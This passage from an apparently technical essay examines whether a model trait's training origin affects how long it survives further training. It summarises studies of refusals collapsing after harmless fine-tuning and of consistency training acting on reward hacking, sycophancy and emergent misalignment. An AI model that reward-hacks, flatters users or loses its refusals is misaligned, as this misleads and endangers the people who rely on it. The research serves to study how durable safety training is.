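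These stores retain information for different lengths of time. In a running average with decay rate β, an old contribution halves after ln 0.5 / ln β updates, which is about 7 updates for β = 0.9, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. A queue of 60,000 entries that replaces 200 at each update holds each entry for 300 updates.

*Phase-HDC* (2026) describes another store, the high-precision copy of the weights that a training program usually keeps when a network uses rounded weights. Without this copy, rounding would erase small updates before they could add up. Suppose the weights are rounded to two decimal places, and the precise values in two models are 0.5049 and 0.4951. Both round to 0.50. If an update then adds 0.0002 to each, the first rounds to 0.51 and the second still rounds to 0.50.

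Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also count the path the weights took as a form of memory. Training on two batches in one order usually gives different weights from training on them in the reverse order, because the first step changes the gradient on the second batch. But the path adds nothing to the training state. It explains how the weights reached their present values, and the next update uses only those values.

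As Sevetlidis and Pavlidis point out, once the state includes all of these stores, the next update can be independent of history "by construction". The claim has content even though anyone can make the past irrelevant by defining the present to include it. A training program keeps a limited number of items between updates, and an engineer can list, save, copy or erase each of them. In ordinary training, none of these items is a record of why a trait arose.

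Some training methods use the past explicitly. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. This requires storing the old weights and a measure of their importance, both of which are part of the training state. Someone could also write a program that protects only traits labelled "selected". Origin would then be an input to the update, and the third premise would be false. But the protection would come from the label, so a by-product mislabelled "selected" would be protected too.

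### What resetting the optimizer removes

A downstream user like the law firm often receives only the weights and starts with a blank optimizer. This discards any effect of earlier gradients that had not yet reached the weights. Sweeney calculates that with β = 0.9, the first gradient in a 16-update window has had 81.5% of its eventual effect by the end of the window, while the last has had only 10%. Resetting the first moment at that point would discard the remaining 18.5% of the first gradient's effect and 90% of the last's.

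It does not undo the changes earlier training made to the weights. One of the traits in Xu's transplant experiments was a preference for oak trees. Moving the full state from the biased copy to the neutral one raised the final measure of this preference by 0.0152. Moving everything except m raised it by 0.0092, about 60% as much.

*Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) combined weights from two training runs, then continued training with a blank optimizer or with the optimizer memory of either run. The combined weights had the same kind of effect under all three conditions.

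Resetting an optimizer's memory can change how much a model forgets, though that memory may not come from the period that produced the trait. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) trained small language models to classify the sentiment of short texts and then sort news stories by topic. During the news training, they reset m, the optimizer's running average of past gradients, while keeping the weights, data and size of the first step the same. After 32 more updates, the reset models had a lower loss on the sentiment task in all six runs with Adam. In the Pythia models, accuracy on that task was about 6 percentage points higher. Part of this advantage came from slower learning of the new task, and most of it disappeared in Pythia when Ruscio and colleagues compared models that had made equal progress on the news stories.

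The harmful part of the first moment, m, consisted mainly of older gradients from the news training. In one run, these added about 5.2 to the main component of the sentiment loss, while gradients left over from the sentiment training added 0.017. Resetting m at the switch between tasks would have removed only the leftover gradients. During a long round of further training, m soon contains almost nothing from the time when the trait arose.

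### When later training resembles earlier training

A different objection is that models with different histories may not get the same further training. Developers tend to keep their goals, reward rules and datasets from one round to the next, and they often mix some old data into the new. A company that rewarded refusals last year will probably reward them again this year. So selected traits may last longer in practice, even if two models in the same state would respond identically to the same data.

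Consider again the two models with identical weights, one from a rule that rewards refusal and one from a rule that rewards caution. Suppose new prompts bring out a kind of answer that neither model gave before, helpful instructions wrapped in warnings. A rule that rewards caution favours these answers, and a rule that rewards refusal does not. With invented figures, the refusal rates after another round of training might look like this:

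| Earlier training rewarded | Later training rewards refusal | Later training rewards caution |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95% | 70% |
| Caution | 95% | 70% |

The two rows of the table are the same, so the earlier rule had no effect, and the whole difference in results comes from the later rule. If each developer keeps its old rule, we see only two of the four results, 95% for the model whose refusals were selected and 70% for the one whose refusals were a by-product. Those two results alone make it look as if the earlier selection made the trait more durable.

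The developer's goals are a confounder here, a common cause of both the trait's origin and the training that follows. In the notation used above,

P(r_N | S₀, H) = Σ_X P(r_N | S₀, X) · P(X | S₀, H).

The first factor on the right describes what a given course of training does to a given state, and it does not depend on the history H. H appears only in the second factor, which describes how likely each course of training is. An experimenter can remove the connection between H and later training by giving both models the same later training or by assigning the later rule at random.

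The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on answers it writes. Two models in the same state, given the same prompts and random draws, write the same answers, so any difference between model A's answers and model B's would come from a difference in their states.

History sometimes influences the later training data. A developer might read the training log, see that refusals were only a by-product, and add refusal examples to protect them. The trait's history would then make it last longer through those examples. Another developer who added the same examples without seeing the log would get the same result.

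### Origin as a cause and as a clue

According to the argument, once the further training is fixed, a model's origin can affect the result only through the full training state. That state can preserve a complete trace of the past. Xu shows that, with exact arithmetic and the usual settings, an AdamW update is reversible. Someone who knows the new state and the data can work out the previous weights, use them to recompute the gradient, and then solve for the previous moment estimates, m and v. Two different states therefore never become identical under the same further training, although the difference can become too small to matter. Resets and rounding can make them identical.

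Origin can also be a useful clue for someone who cannot interpret the weights. Suppose that refusals come in a sturdy form, which keeps 90% of its strength through a round of further training, and a fragile form, which keeps 50%, and that 80% of selected refusals are sturdy but only 40% of by-products are. A forecaster who knows only the origin should expect a selected refusal habit to keep 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of its strength, and a by-product 66%. The origin would add nothing for someone who could tell which form a model had. These figures are invented, and the real difference could be smaller or go the other way.

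Equal behaviour at the checkpoint is a much weaker condition than equal state. In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) tested whether a network's current predictions contain everything relevant to how it responds to further training. They gave copies of an image classifier a few updates on the same pictures with different distortions, such as blur or altered colours, followed by identical updates for all the copies. They argue that if the predictions contained everything relevant, the identical updates could not make the copies' predictions easier to tell apart.

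In 35 of 50 setups, the predictions moved further apart. Resetting the optimizer before the identical updates reduced this number to 22 and reversed the direction of the change in 14 setups, so the optimizer was responsible for much of the effect. By the same reasoning, the 22 remaining cases mean that the weights also contained something relevant that the predictions did not reveal.

Two models can be interchangeable without having identical states, however. Xu treats two states as equivalent if they would produce the same outputs under every course of further training being considered. Models A and B would meet this standard for the law firm's purposes if their refusals still matched after training on any set of contract summaries the firm might use. A shared refusal rate of 95% before that training does not show that they would.

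## How curvature and shared parameters decide what changes

Two chatbots with the same refusal rate can respond differently to the same further training for two reasons. The same data may change their weights differently, and the same weight change may alter their refusals by different amounts. For a small update, one formula covers both effects.

### The effect of one update

Let b be the strength of a disposition, such as the average log-odds of a refusal on a fixed set of prompts. Its gradient ∇b lists how fast b would rise if each weight went up slightly. When an update adds a small change δ to the weights,

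b(θ + δ) ≈ b(θ) + ∇b · δ.

Gradient descent on a new loss L makes the change δ = −η∇L, so

Δb ≈ −η ∇b · ∇L.

The dot product multiplies two slopes for every weight and adds up the results:

∇b · ∇L = Σᵢ (∂b/∂θᵢ)(∂L/∂θᵢ).

A weight contributes to this sum only if the trait and the new loss both depend on it. If summarising contracts used one set of weights and refusing used another, the sum would be zero, and an update on contract summaries would not change refusals. Lowering the new loss weakens the trait when the sum is positive and strengthens it when the sum is negative.

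The effects of changes to shared weights can also cancel out. Suppose b rises at a rate of 1 with each of two weights, while L rises at a rate of 2 with one and falls at a rate of 2 with the other. The sum of the products is 1 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0, so the trait stays the same even though the update changes both weights it uses.

### Two traits and two weights

A network with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, can illustrate what this means for durability. The selected trait is S = θ₁, and the by-product is H = 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂. Both weights start at 0, and the old loss is ½(1 − S)².

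This loss depends only on the first weight, so training changes only that weight and ends at (1, 0). S rises to 1. H doesn't affect the loss, but it rises to 0.6 because it also depends on the first weight.

Now a new objective replaces the old one, and the network takes a single step of length 0.5 against the new gradient. Here are the results for three possible gradients:

| New gradient | Weights after the step | S (was 1) | H (was 0.6) |
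|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.2 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the gradient (1, 0), both traits lose half their strength. With (0, 1), the selected trait loses nothing and the by-product loses two thirds. With (0.8, −0.6), the selected trait loses 40% and the by-product loses nothing, because its two contributions cancel (0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0). The history and checkpoint are the same in every row, yet the selected trait can be more durable than the by-product, less durable or equally durable.

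The traits might still differ on average. If new gradients pointed in random directions, S and H would typically change by the same amount, since both have gradients of length 1. But H started at only 0.6 because only part of its gradient lay along the training path, so the same change would be a larger share of its initial strength. Matching the traits on starting strength would remove this difference.

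### What curvature adds

The first-order formula treats both gradients as fixed, but they change as the weights move. Curvature describes these changes. Write g for ∇L at the checkpoint and ∇²b for the Hessian of b, the table of second derivatives that gives how each slope changes as each weight moves. For one update, the next term in the approximation is

Δb ≈ −η ∇b · g + ½η² gᵀ(∇²b)g.

Over many small updates, the new loss's gradient turns as well. If t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, then

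Δb ≈ −t ∇b · g + ½t² [∇b · (∇²L)g + gᵀ(∇²b)g].

The term with ∇²L matters most when the new task seems harmless at first. Suppose the network at (1, 0) trains on the new loss θ₂(2 − θ₁). Its gradient there is (0, 1), which has no overlap with S, and a step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weights to (1, −0.5). The gradient is now (0.5, 1), so the next step moves the weights to (0.75, −1). S has lost a quarter of its strength, though checking the gradient at the original checkpoint would have shown no threat to it.

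The term with ∇²b can make steady erosion look like a sudden collapse. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and every hundred updates lower its log-odds of refusing by 1, its refusal rate falls from 99% to 97, 93, 83, 64 and then 40%. The rate drops 6 points in the first 200 updates and 53 in the next 300, even though the log-odds fall steadily throughout.

The curvature of the old loss plays a different part. It is tempting to picture a well-trained trait as sitting in a steep valley that holds the weights in place. But a loss pulls on the weights only while the model is training on it. Once a new objective has replaced it, the old loss's curvature only tells us how much damage a given movement does. At the bottom of the valley, that damage is

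ΔL_old ≈ ½ δᵀ(∇²L_old)δ.

In the two-weight network, the three steps in the table raise the old loss by 0.125, 0 and 0.08. If the old loss curved more sharply, the same steps would raise it more. Flatness may also help explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model broadly harmful. The broadly harmful solution has proved more stable than one limited to that kind of advice.

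### How history shapes the gradients

Someone who thinks origins matter could object that the two-weight example leaves out the most important effect of history. S and H are linear, so their gradients never change. In a real network, training changes how sensitive each trait is to each weight, and a long period of selection might make a trait less sensitive to later training.

Training history can affect how much a later update changes a network's behavior. Suppose the behavior is measured by S, the product of two weights u and v, and two copies of the network are trained on the same loss until S = 1. One copy starts at (0.1, 0.1) and ends at (1, 1). The other starts near (1.94, 0) and ends near (2, 0.5), because gradient descent with small steps keeps u² − v² nearly constant. The gradient of S is (v, u), so if the new loss is S itself, one small update with learning rate η changes S by about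 −η(u² + v²). The change is about −2η in the first copy and −4.25η in the second.

The two copies behave identically, but S is about twice as easy to remove from the second. This difference comes from their histories, because their weights started in different places. Both copies have S for the same reason, which is that training selected for it.

Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar problem for decades. The multivariate breeder's equation, or Lande's equation, predicts how selection changes the average traits of a population in one generation:

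Δz̄ = Gβ.

Here z̄ lists the average traits, β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait directly, and G is a table with the traits' genetic variances on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. *Fruit of Preterition*, a set of online mathematical notes, matches this equation to gradient descent. Let J be the network's Jacobian, whose rows are the gradients of its outputs or traits. If the loss depends on the weights only through these outputs, one update changes them by

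Δz ≈ −η JJᵀr,

where r lists how fast the loss rises with each output. The matrix JJᵀ takes the place of G, and −r takes the place of β. In the first two-weight network, JJᵀ has 1s on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, which is why H rose by 0.6 when training raised S by 1.

In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) applied the breeder's equation to *Brassica rapa*, a fast-growing relative of cabbage. They used data from an experiment that bred the tallest plants in one line and the shortest in another for three generations, and they tracked plant height, three measures of flower size and 12 scent compounds. For each trait, they separated the direct response (the trait's variance multiplied by the selection on it) from the indirect response (the sum of its covariances with other traits, each multiplied by the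 selection on that other trait).

The breeders selected only for height, but most of the scents, though not flower size, also changed in the direction the equation predicted. In another experiment, where bumblebees did the selecting, three scent compounds increased even though the estimated direct selection on them was negative, because their covariance with other traits outweighed it.

Selection also changed G. In the tall line, the genetic variance of height fell to about 2.8 cm², compared with about 23 cm² in the unselected control line. By the breeder's equation, the same direct selection on height would produce only about an eighth of the response. So past selection can make a selected trait harder to change, much as the objection supposes. But in the short line, where breeders also selected on height, the variance stayed at about 23 cm². You therefore couldn't have predicted which line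 would respond more to further selection just from knowing that height had been under selection.

*Variation in mutational (co)variances* (Mallard, Noble and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that shows how selection can have this effect. Without mutation, recombination or selection on combinations of traits, one generation changes G by −GββᵀG. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, and selection of strength 0.2 acts on one of them. The selected trait's variance falls by 4% and the other trait's by 1.4%, so the selected trait becomes slightly harder to change.

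This mechanism doesn't carry over directly to a network, because selection uses up genetic variation in a population and gradient descent has no such variation in the weights to use up. In the linear network, training leaves JJᵀ unchanged. In a nonlinear network, JJᵀ changes because the Jacobian changes, and the product example shows that the result can depend on the starting weights.

The way traits become linked in evolution may be a closer parallel. *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes theoretical work in which traits evolve positive correlations when selection favours them together and negative ones when it pushes them in opposite directions. Similarly, rewarding caution and refusal together might make a network use more of the same weights for both, so that later training against one would weaken the other. But the cause of such a link can be hard to establish, even in biology. *Developmental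 lines of least resistance predict standing genetic covariation* notes that genetic covariance could resemble patterns of development because development produced it, or because selection shaped both separately.

The objection is right that training history shapes the quantities in the formulas, but the gradients and Hessians at the checkpoint already reflect its effects. Researchers can look for differences in sensitivity by comparing the Jacobians of copies that behave alike. They cannot tell from the formulas whether direct selection tends to leave a trait less exposed to later objectives.

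### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a chatbot's refusals. This is puzzling if refusals depend on only a few of the directions in which the weights can move. In a model with a billion weights, a random step would put about one ten-millionth of its squared length into any fixed set of 100 directions.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that curvature explains the damage. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly a model's output probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. Moving a distance δ in a direction with Fisher curvature λ lowers the log-probability of good answers by about ½λδ². In their account, alignment is concentrated in a few sharply curved directions. An unrelated task's gradient initially has almost no component along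 these directions, but the curvature of the new loss turns the gradient towards them as training proceeds, as in the example with θ₂(2 − θ₁).

The weights then move into the sensitive directions by at least about ½γt², where t is the training time and γ measures how strongly the new loss's curvature pushes the weights there, scaled by how sensitive those directions are. The damage depends on the square of this movement, so it grows at least like γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time would multiply this lower bound by 16.

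This fourth-power law assumes that the original model is optimal for the safety skill, that training takes infinitely small steps, that t is small, and that the initial overlap with the sensitive directions is tiny. If that overlap is ε, measured on the same scale as γ, first-order movement could offset the turn until about t = 2ε/γ.

Even with these assumptions, the proof has a gap. Its estimate of the damage leaves an error that can grow like t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. With both constants set to 1, the error at t = 0.1 could be as large as 0.001, while the predicted damage is 0.0000125. The sensitive directions may also turn during training, which corresponds to the ∇²b term. Springer and colleagues allow for this in an appendix, but they still get t⁴ growth only if the turning is weaker than the push from the new loss.

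Springer and colleagues estimated Fisher curvature from 100 safe answers and found that it was concentrated in a few directions. They then fine-tuned two small chatbots on seven datasets and calculated how much the weight changes overlapped with those directions. An automated judge rated Llama-3.2-3B's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The average was 1.11 before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning raised it to between 1.38 and 1.77 on three harmless datasets, to 3.65 on bad medical advice, and to 3.82 on risky financial advice.

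The overlap was also much larger for the two kinds of bad advice. But it did not identify a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had chosen to break safety, even though that set raised the harmfulness score to 3.70. It also showed no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small additional matrices. Because the overlap uses the total change in the weights, it does not show whether they moved straight into the sensitive directions or turned towards them. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ or check whether damage grows with the fourth power of time. A steady fall in log-odds could also produce the sudden failures that they want to explain with the law.

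### A flatter geometry that still breaks

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with explicit refusals. Neither model then gave an unsafe answer on their main test. After fine-tuning on just 100 ordinary instructions, however, the Llama model answered unsafely 59.6% of the time and the Qwen model 67.5%, so training directly on thousands of refusals had not made refusal durable.

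Guo and colleagues also found that safety curvature was concentrated. Before the extra safety training, one direction accounted for 49% of the curvature in the 64 strongest directions, compared with 27% for science questions. But the extra safety training lowered the largest curvatures about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on the 100 ordinary instructions then multiplied the largest curvature in one of the last layer's matrices by 11.2, while the largest curvatures in the middle layers kept falling.

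The researchers conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer connects this to a refusal. After the harmless fine-tuning, internal signals for refusing still grew through the later layers, but signals for complying grew more. Starting the Llama model's answers with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero. These results are good evidence that much of the mechanism for refusing had survived.

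Another experiment copied the last layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing over complying. This is weaker evidence that the last layer caused the failure, because the model calculates its next word almost directly from that activity. Copying it would restore most of the preference even if the damage were in an earlier layer.

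Both papers report that safety curvature is concentrated in a few directions. Springer and colleagues compare directions within one checkpoint, while Guo and colleagues compare the same model at different times, so their seemingly conflicting conclusions about whether an aligned model is sharply curved can both be true. For example, if the curvatures in three directions fall from 100, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.01 and 0.01, the model becomes much flatter overall, but one direction is still 100 times as curved as each of the others.

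The hundredfold drop also depends on how Guo and colleagues measured curvature. They used the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal on examples from the safety training set. Training on those examples makes the refusals more likely, which shrinks the gradients. In a simple model that either refuses or helps, this measure is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing, so it falls a hundredfold when p rises from 50% to 95%. The standard Fisher curvature, proportional to p(1 − p), falls only about fivefold. Much of the flattening could therefore reflect the higher probability of the refusals the model had just learned.

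Lower confidence after the harmless fine-tuning could also explain some of the later rise in curvature. It would not by itself explain why curvature rose in the last layers but kept falling in the middle ones, so something specific to the last layers probably changed. Guo and colleagues measured this rise only after refusals had collapsed, so it may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

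The explanations are compatible, since a turning gradient could be what disrupts the last layers. Guo and colleagues also found that choosing the 100 instructions whose gradients conflicted least with safety did not prevent the collapse. In the Llama model with the most safety training, 55 to 71% of answers were still unsafe, depending on how they ranked the instructions. This fits the claim that little overlap at the start does not guarantee that safety survives. But the lowest-conflict instructions in an ordinary dataset may still overlap with refusal, so the first-order term could have caused the collapse.

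### Rescaled weights

Curvature is also hard to compare between models, because it depends on how a network divides a calculation among its weights. The product network computes the same S with weights of (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (10, 0.1), but the largest curvature of the old loss, u² + v², is 2, 4.25 and about 100 respectively. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that in a common type of network, this kind of rescaling can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing any output.

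The size of a model's gradients can also change without changing what the model computes. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each attention head compares words using the product of two matrices, called the query and the key. Multiplying one matrix by a number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the product unchanged but rescales both gradients. Kim (2026) proves in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that such rescaling can put a model's components in any order of gradient size. In one test, two versions of a text classifier made identical predictions. After a pruning method removed the 22 attention heads with the smallest gradients from each, one version scored 95% and the other 51%.

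Dinh and colleagues criticised the idea that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data. Performance on new data depends only on the function a network computes, but durability also depends on how the optimizer moves the weights, which rescaling changes. Kim (2026) tested this in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* by rescaling a language model with 124 million weights at a checkpoint and resuming training with a fresh optimizer. The loss barely changed at first, but after 5,000 updates the rescaled model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 24.6, compared with 20.8 for the original.

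So curvature in the actual weights can matter to durability, but its largest value can rise even as a trait becomes more durable. Suppose that a trait and a new task overlap only in matrix A, which is paired with matrix B. Multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 makes the trait's and the task's gradients in A ten times smaller. Under plain gradient descent, the first-order damage to the trait then falls a hundredfold. But curvature along the weights in B rises a hundredfold, so the model looks sharper.

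Springer and colleagues found more overlap in the query and key matrices than elsewhere and suggested that these matrices may be especially important for alignment, but differences in scale could produce the same pattern. In Guo and colleagues' models, the matrix whose curvature rose 11.2 times also belongs to a query-key pair. For rescaling alone to explain that rise, the matrix would have to become more than three times smaller and its partner more than three times larger, which is unlikely after such brief fine-tuning.

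Before comparing two checkpoints, researchers can rebalance each pair of matrices by rescaling them so that the two matrices have the same overall size. In Kim's experiment, rebalancing when training resumed and every 50 updates afterwards brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the original's. But a measurement on rebalanced weights shows how the rebalanced model will train, so a law firm that trains the downloaded model without rebalancing it may get a different result.

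## What the new objective rewards, ignores or opposes

How long a trait lasts depends on whether further training opposes it, neither rewards nor opposes it, or keeps rewarding what the earlier training rewarded. A refusal habit might survive months of training on contract summaries, then disappear after an afternoon of training on helpful answers to dangerous requests. A trait's durability can therefore be defined only relative to a particular kind of further training.

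The test for a trait's origin, comparing the scores of a refusal and a helpful answer in the same tone, also shows how a new objective treats refusal. If the refusal scores higher, the objective rewards refusal. If the helpful answer scores higher, it opposes refusal. If the scores are equal, or if dangerous requests never come up in the new training, it ignores refusal. By this test, continuing model A's old training rewards refusal, while continuing model B's ignores refusal itself, although it may preserve refusals by preserving the cautious style.

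An objective that ignores a trait can still change it, because the objective's gradient may overlap with the trait's gradient in the shared weights. It can strengthen or weaken the trait, much as the owl influence in Xu's experiments raised the preference for owls under one continuation and lowered it under another.

### Drift under neutral training

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of drift in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. Like Xu, they studied the subliminal transfer of preferences for animals. As a control, they trained five language models on data from a teacher with no added preference, using either number sequences or worked solutions to school maths problems. During training, they measured how likely each model was to begin its answer to questions like "What is your favorite animal?" with a particular animal.

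Even in the control runs, some animals' probabilities rose, some fell, and some jumped and then came back. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more. The correlation between an animal's starting probability and the standard deviation of its probability during training was 0.83 for the maths solutions (40 data points) and 0.87 for the number sequences (60 data points).

This correlation doesn't show that stronger traits are less stable, because the probability scale could produce much of it. If training adds 0.2 to the log-odds of two answers with probabilities of 1% and 10%, the probabilities rise to about 1.2% and 12%. The second rises about nine times as much, although the change in log-odds is the same. A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. This factor grows almost in proportion to p when p is small, but shrinks again as p approaches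 1. The correlation is therefore no reason to expect a 95% refusal rate to be especially unstable.

Yanagisawa and colleagues could predict the fluctuations without knowing how a model had come to favour pandas. Starting probability, which can be measured at the checkpoint, accounted for 69% of the variance in fluctuation in the runs on maths solutions and 76% in the runs on number sequences. How the preference arose might explain some of the rest, but they did not study that. The kind of further training probably mattered too. The same difference in starting probability went with about five times as much extra fluctuation in the maths runs as in the number runs, though the two also differed in batch size and other settings.

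Gupta and colleagues found larger changes from training that did not contain the relevant situation. In one of their controls, they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma on each model's own answers to questions without hints, mixed with general instructions. Llama became more likely to follow misleading hints, while Gemma became less likely to, improving about two thirds as much as it did when trained specifically to resist them.

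### What an untreated model can correct

A comparison model corrects for this drift. Gupta and colleagues predicted that ordinary fine-tuning would erase at least a quarter of the improvement from each of their four methods for making models resist hints. On Gemma, it appeared to do so for three of the methods, until the researchers subtracted the original model's own change.

Subtracting the comparison model's change can mislead because the two models start out following hints at different rates. Suppose the original follows hints 50% of the time and the resistant model 5%, and neutral training adds 0.5 to the log-odds of following a hint in both. The original rises to 62% and the resistant model to 8%. The gap grows from 45 to 54 points, so the formula for the share retained gives 120%, as if the resistance had become stronger, even though the gap in log-odds has not changed. It is safer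 to make the correction on both scales and be suspicious of any result that appears on only one.

The untreated model matters less when comparing how long two traits last. If models A and B come from the same original and start with the same refusal rate, researchers subtract the same amount from both, which cannot change their order. Comparing A and B with the untreated model then shows only whether either trait has faded beyond ordinary drift. If A and B come from different originals, each needs its own untreated model.

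The "neutral" data must also be equally new to every model. Gupta and colleagues took their neutral data from the same source file as the general instructions used in bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), one of the four methods. BCT lost the least on Gemma before the correction, and familiarity with the data could be part of the reason.

### One procedure, four traits

BCT is a form of consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts. Most of these methods use the model's own outputs as training data, so they need no human labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) applied seven of them to models with known faults.

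They first fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to score well), emergent misalignment, sycophancy, or reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. They then applied consistency training and measured whether the fault became more or less common. The table gives the share of runs in which it became less common, followed by the average change under BCT and under activation consistency training (ACT), which matches a model's internal activity, rather than its words, across prompts.

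| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

Whether a fault was trained directly or generalized from other data does not explain how consistency training affected it. The reward-hacking models had trained on examples of reward hacking. The models with emergent misalignment had trained on narrower data, such as risky financial advice, and become more broadly harmful. The sycophantic models had trained only on replies confirming users' correct answers, but they went on to confirm wrong answers too. Neither broad harmfulness nor agreement with wrong answers was in the training data, yet consistency training usually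 reduced the first and increased the second. It also usually reduced reward hacking, which was in the data. The faults differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that origin is irrelevant, but knowing a fault's origin would not have helped predict these results.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes brittle behaviour and strengthens coherent behaviour. Their reward-hacking models used many different tricks, while the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. To test this, they gave the same prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that the two models' answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This evidence is indirect because they compared two models, while a brittle behaviour should vary when the prompt to a single model changes.

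When Africa and Mani trained models on a single one of the models' own answers to each prompt, with no selection or revision, reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points on average, but it rose by 7.8 points when the models revised their answers first and by 4.2 when they chose the answer they were most confident in. Training a model on its own answers may therefore be enough to weaken its reward hacking, while the increase in sycophancy seems to depend on how the method selects or revises those answers. It is not clear how selection would increase sycophancy, since in most cases higher-scoring answers were hardly more or less misaligned than the rest.

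Consistency training uses the model's own answers as targets, so it supports whatever traits those answers contain, including any of the four faults, even though nobody labels an answer as good or bad. Africa and Mani use this to explain why ACT and BCT increased sycophancy in their experiments, when the same methods had reduced it in earlier work on ordinary chatbots. Their models were already sycophantic, often even on the "clean" prompts that supplied the targets. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. One of their clean prompts asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which gives the model no opinion to agree with, so any sycophancy in the answer would have to be something like praise.

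The effect also depended on the starting model. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the Llama base models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. To know whether a procedure will oppose or support a trait, developers need to look at the targets it produces for their own model.

Refusals also changed, although none of these methods targeted them. On a standard test, the average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. A score that starts at 0.003 has almost no room to fall, so the consistent increase is less informative than it may seem.

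### Replaying the old objective

So far, further training has not included the original objective. When it does, a trait's origin has a clear role, as the network with two weights illustrates. Its selected trait is S = θ₁ and its by-product is H = 0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂. Suppose the network starts again from the weights (1, 0), takes one step on a new objective, and then trains on the old loss, ½(1 − S)², until that loss reaches zero. The old loss depends only on θ₁, so this training returns θ₁ to 1 and leaves θ₂ where the new objective put it.

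| New gradient | S and H after the new step | Weights after replay | S after replay | H after replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0.2 | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.2 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.6 and 0.6 | (1, 0.3) | 1 | 0.84 |

S always returns to 1. H recovers fully in the first row, because all of its loss came through θ₁. In the second row it stays at 0.2, and in the third it ends up stronger than it started. Replay restores only the part of H that depends on the selected trait.

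The difference grows over repeated rounds. If each round moves θ₂ by 0.5 in a random direction, the standard deviation of H after n rounds is 0.4√n. After four rounds that deviation is 0.8, more than H's original strength, while S is still exactly 1.

When further training replays the old loss, a selected trait is more durable than a by-product because the loss that selected it still applies. This is consistent with the argument that the present state screens off the past, since the replayed loss is part of the further training and would protect S whatever its origin. A by-product can also be fully protected if it depends only on what the old loss controls. For example, if model B's refusals were inseparable from its cautious style, rewarding the style would preserve them.

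Training on the old loss until it reaches zero after every step is unusually thorough. Developers more often mix some old examples into the new data, which gives a compromise. Suppose the new objective adds a loss of 0.5S, which pushes S down, and the old loss has weight w. The combined loss is lowest at

S = 1 − 0.5/w,

which is 0.5 when w is 1 and 0.9 when w is 5. The old pressure no longer restores the trait completely, and how much survives depends on how heavily the developer weights it.

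Replay also protected a trait in the simulations in *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), which used small neural networks, not language models. Each network chose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct in 144 situations. In 60 of these, the simulated humans never rewarded completing the task, so completing it counted as a violation. The networks first trained on the simulated humans' rewards, seeing each situation about 139 times, and then moved to a "sandbox" that rewarded only task completion.

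Some of the networks learned to predict which action would earn the reward. These networks had all been through the same long period of training on human rewards, but it protected against violations only when the network kept training on its whole history. With this replay, the violation probability was 0.12 after 21 sandbox exposures to each situation, compared with above 0.97 after only 3.5 exposures without it.

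The figure of 0.12 is close to what simple counting would give. After 21 sandbox exposures, the stored history for one of these situations contains about 139 examples that favour conduct and 21 that favour the task, so 13% of the examples favour a violation. Brennan and colleagues also analyse an idealized learner that counts its experiences in this way. Starting from even odds, its probability of a violation after n_H exposures to human rewards and n sandbox exposures is

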